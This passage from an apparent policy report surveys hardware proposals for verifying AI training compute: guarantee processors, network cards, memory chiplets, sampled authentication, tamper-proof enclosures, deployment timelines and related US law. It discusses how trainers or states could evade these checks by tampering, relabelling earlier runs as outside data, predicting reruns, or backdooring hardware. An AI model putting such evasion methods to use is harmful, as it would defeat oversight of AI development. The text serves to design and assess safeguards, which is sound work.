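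*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls the small chip a guarantee processor and works out the design in more detail. The processor would check a rule locally and sign a certificate that the trainer had followed it, without revealing the workload. It could also block data from being sent to chips outside an approved list, or stop the accelerator altogether.

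For an audit, the enclosure only has to show signs of tampering that an inspector can find later. But a trainer might openly break the rule and the enclosure at the same time, so a guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that disables the accelerator when somebody opens it, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

#### Rechecking part of each result

Petrie and Aarne most want to develop a version in which the trainer's software declares each operation, such as a matrix product or a transfer to another chip, as it happens. The guarantee processor recalculates a random part of each result and compares it with the accelerator's output.

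They suggest making the processor as fast as one of the 192 processing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, so it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. In a matrix with 33.6 million entries, it would recheck about 175,000, compared with the 4,605 that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would sample for a zero-knowledge proof. If the trainer had altered 1,000 entries, the processor would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. However, it would have to round exactly as the accelerator's matrix units do, or accept small differences.

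Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declarations would amount to 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for a job on 100,000 of them. No single guarantee processor could store the whole log, so the processors would have to share the analysis.

#### Counting operations across chips

A limit on total computing is easier to check because each chip needs only a short summary, but simple addition can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, for a total of 3,000. If each chip kept only one running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, making 5,000.

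Petrie and Aarne therefore have each processor keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. When a message arrives, the processor sets each count to the higher of its own value and the message's. The list of counts takes about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which is small next to the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

A trainer could try to hide earlier work by feeding the output of one run into the next as "outside data". To prevent this, the processor would log a hash of any outside data. It would accept large amounts only if an auditor had inspected the data or had recorded its hash some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take more than two years.

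### Network cards and memory chiplets

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, which connects a server's accelerators to the rest of the cluster. Data centres can replace this card without changing the accelerator. Current cards handle up to 100 gigabytes a second and already include programmable processors and encryption circuits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe the proposed version as a network card with a verification chiplet, a small chip that shares a package with others.

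Like the network tap, the card doesn't handle traffic between GPUs in the same server. To check the GPUs' calculations, it would have to read their memory directly. Petrie and Aarne warn that these reads pass through several other components, so a sophisticated trainer might be able to falsify them. They add that, at the time of writing, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from making such reads, so combining the card with attested mode would probably need Nvidia's help.

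Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* moves the check closer to the arithmetic, using a chiplet beneath the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that hold an accelerator's weights and data. The chiplet observes memory traffic directly and can attest to memory snapshots, the instructions the GPU received, or the results of random checks on its calculations. This doesn't require trusting the main accelerator chip, and the chiplet's position under the memory makes tampering harder. Several leading accelerators use the same memory standard, so one design could fit them all.

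Fused attention would probably make the chiplet's work harder. The GPU never writes the table of scores to memory, so the chiplet could observe only the inputs and the final output, and would have to recalculate everything in between.

| Design | What it observes | What it signs | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path | All data and instructions going in or out | Certificates that the trainer followed a rule | Data, or the accelerator itself |
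| Network card | Traffic between servers, plus direct reads of memory | The same certificates | Traffic to other servers |
| Memory chiplet | Traffic between the accelerator and its memory | Snapshots, instructions and results of random checks | Blocking is not its stated purpose |

#### Adjustable checking

In each of these designs, the accelerator runs normally while a separate circuit checks a sample. None of them switches the accelerator between fast mode and comparison mode, and the closest feature to a selectable level of verification is the sample size.

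Petrie and Aarne explain most fully how this could work for network messages. They estimate that encrypting and authenticating all the traffic between GPUs in a server would take computing power equal to about 3% of an H100's, and that doing the same for memory traffic would take 11%. If the guarantee processor can't manage that, it can authenticate a random sample. The sender and receiver use a shared secret seed to choose a random number of blocks, between 0 and 2N, to skip before each real signature. The skipped blocks carry fake signatures, so an attacker can't tell which signatures are real.

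With N set to 100, about 1% of blocks carry a real signature. If the receiver checks half of those and an attacker alters 300 blocks, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Raising N reduces both the work and the protection. The encryption circuit would probably have to run all the time, because otherwise its power use could reveal which blocks had real signatures. Petrie and Aarne would always authenticate the most important messages, such as the operation counts. They concede that sampling makes the overall security harder to reason about. Sampling also leaves the data unencrypted.

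Comparison mode has a use inside the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers, which run the same instructions and vote on the result. The vote would protect against a backdoor in one of them, so here the comparison guards against dishonesty by a manufacturer rather than by the trainer. Three copies of one compromised design would give the same result, and the vote would miss the backdoor. However, using more suppliers gives an attacker more chances to insert a processor that sabotages the machine.

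### Whether the enclosure would hold

The signatures are only as reliable as the enclosure that protects the key. Petrie and Aarne expect a company under domestic regulation to cheat only if it can avoid being caught, which would mean involving few employees and tampering with few devices. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cars pass emissions tests they should have failed. The software in those cars detected when they were being tested and switched to cleaner settings. A trainer could do something similar if it could predict the reruns.

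A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret effort, or thousands if it broke a treaty openly. The state might also help design the hardware and leave a weakness in it. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably break the best enclosures available today, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because someone stealing a model might need to open only one enclosure, while a large secret training run would require opening thousands.

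The enclosures also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in. Repairs are another problem. Meta's 54-day Llama run had nearly eight unplanned interruptions a day, many of them from hardware faults. An enclosure around many accelerators is easier to build but more likely to contain one that fails, and opening it for repairs gives a trainer an excuse to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the enclosure can stay closed.

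### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres. They estimated that the hardware could be in use within two to four years if existing network cards or firmware were enough. If chip designers had to build it into new accelerators, they expected 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four years to change the leading designs, and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier training. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to build a mature prototype. Industry would then have to develop it further, so the three years don't include deployment. The essay's author also worked on the flexHEG reports, so this isn't an independent estimate.

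Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, including design, formal checks, manufacturing, certification and installation across clusters. They think open hardware would take longer because countries would have to agree on the design. However, they are promoting a rival proposal, and its timetable is also uncertain.

The two estimates for new chips overlap between six and about eight years, so the main disagreement is over whether retrofitted parts would be good enough. Retrofitting could save several years, but it relies on components that a trainer can more easily disconnect or deceive.

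#### Chips already in use

New hardware would not cover accelerators that lack it. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. If that continued and every new chip had a guarantee processor, the old chips would provide 43% of that computing power after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

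The number of old chips would fall only through breakdowns, even as their share shrank. A trainer could still do anything with them in three years that it can do today. Petrie and Aarne count them as displaced because frontier models will need more computing by then. That is reasonable for a rule about the largest models of the day, but not for a fixed limit such as 10²⁶ operations. An agreement with a fixed limit would need a register of the old chips, retrofits or inspections.

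### Vendors, privacy and control

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a handful of companies own the relevant chip designs, and that a treaty can't depend on one company's supply chain. The flexHEG researchers' answer is to open the design to inspection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends an open-source guarantee processor, perhaps based on existing security chips such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Inspectors could then compare random samples of manufactured chips with the published design.

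This reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. Accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, so retrofits that change firmware need the manufacturer's cooperation. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a student report that Aarne supervised, lists untrusted suppliers among the main problems with certificates signed by chips. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly broken hardware security and that nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after manufacture.

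Petrie and colleagues promise that the device would never send information out without its owner's permission and that it could work without an internet connection. IFP also says the hardware would avoid intrusive surveillance. These claims fit a device that checks a rule locally and signs a yes or no, but they fit less well with some other options in the same proposal. In one, trainers would give auditors full memory snapshots, code and data. In another, an outside body would have to approve the list of chips in each cluster before work began. Automatic checks can also raise false alarms, and a trainer might then have to reveal its real workload to clear itself.

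#### Power to switch chips off

The most serious objection is to devices that enforce rules as well as verify compliance. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the secure processor could block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update about every three months. Whoever controls the updates could then shut down a company's AI work or a country's AI industry. Ruiloba Portilla lists abuse by adversaries and concentration of power among the concerns about chips that block forbidden work.

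The proposed safeguard is to require several parties to sign each update. If five parties hold keys and three signatures are enough, no single party can impose a new rule, but any three can. Petrie and colleagues would also let owners return permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, but Petrie and Aarne point out that nobody could then force owners to fix a security flaw in that basic version.

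They also warn that a state could use a backdoor to introduce subtle errors into another country's training, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. The errors would look like silent data corruption to the victim. Comparison mode might expose them if they affected only one unit of a pair.

An audit doesn't require the power to switch chips off. A device that only observes and signs would avoid most of these dangers, although a trainer could then ignore it and accept the consequences of a failed audit.

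### Laws and programmes up to December 2026

The US bill that comes closest to this subject is the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to help verify whether someone has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination, and periodic inspections could be enough. As CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* explains, location verification helps regulators determine where chips are. It doesn't show what they compute, so in an audit it could at best help to find uncounted chips.

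As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, but Congress had not yet passed the package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). No law appears to require chips to verify their computations.

Official support for that goal has gone to research. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report, and two of its staff co-authored the 2024 proposal. That proposal describes work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype was a starting point for other researchers and wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne say that an existing prototype relies on detailed measurements of power use, which are hard to falsify but reveal much less about a calculation than the data itself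 does.

Software for existing chips is closer to use. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on signed records of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine started with, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded later. This resembles the job hash and input root in the illustrative protocol. Petrie and Aarne think such records could be good enough for domestic regulation, but probably not secure against a sophisticated trainer with unrestricted access to the machines.

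*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to explore the possibilities and limits of joint verification. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and verification tools would later allow the data centres to reopen.
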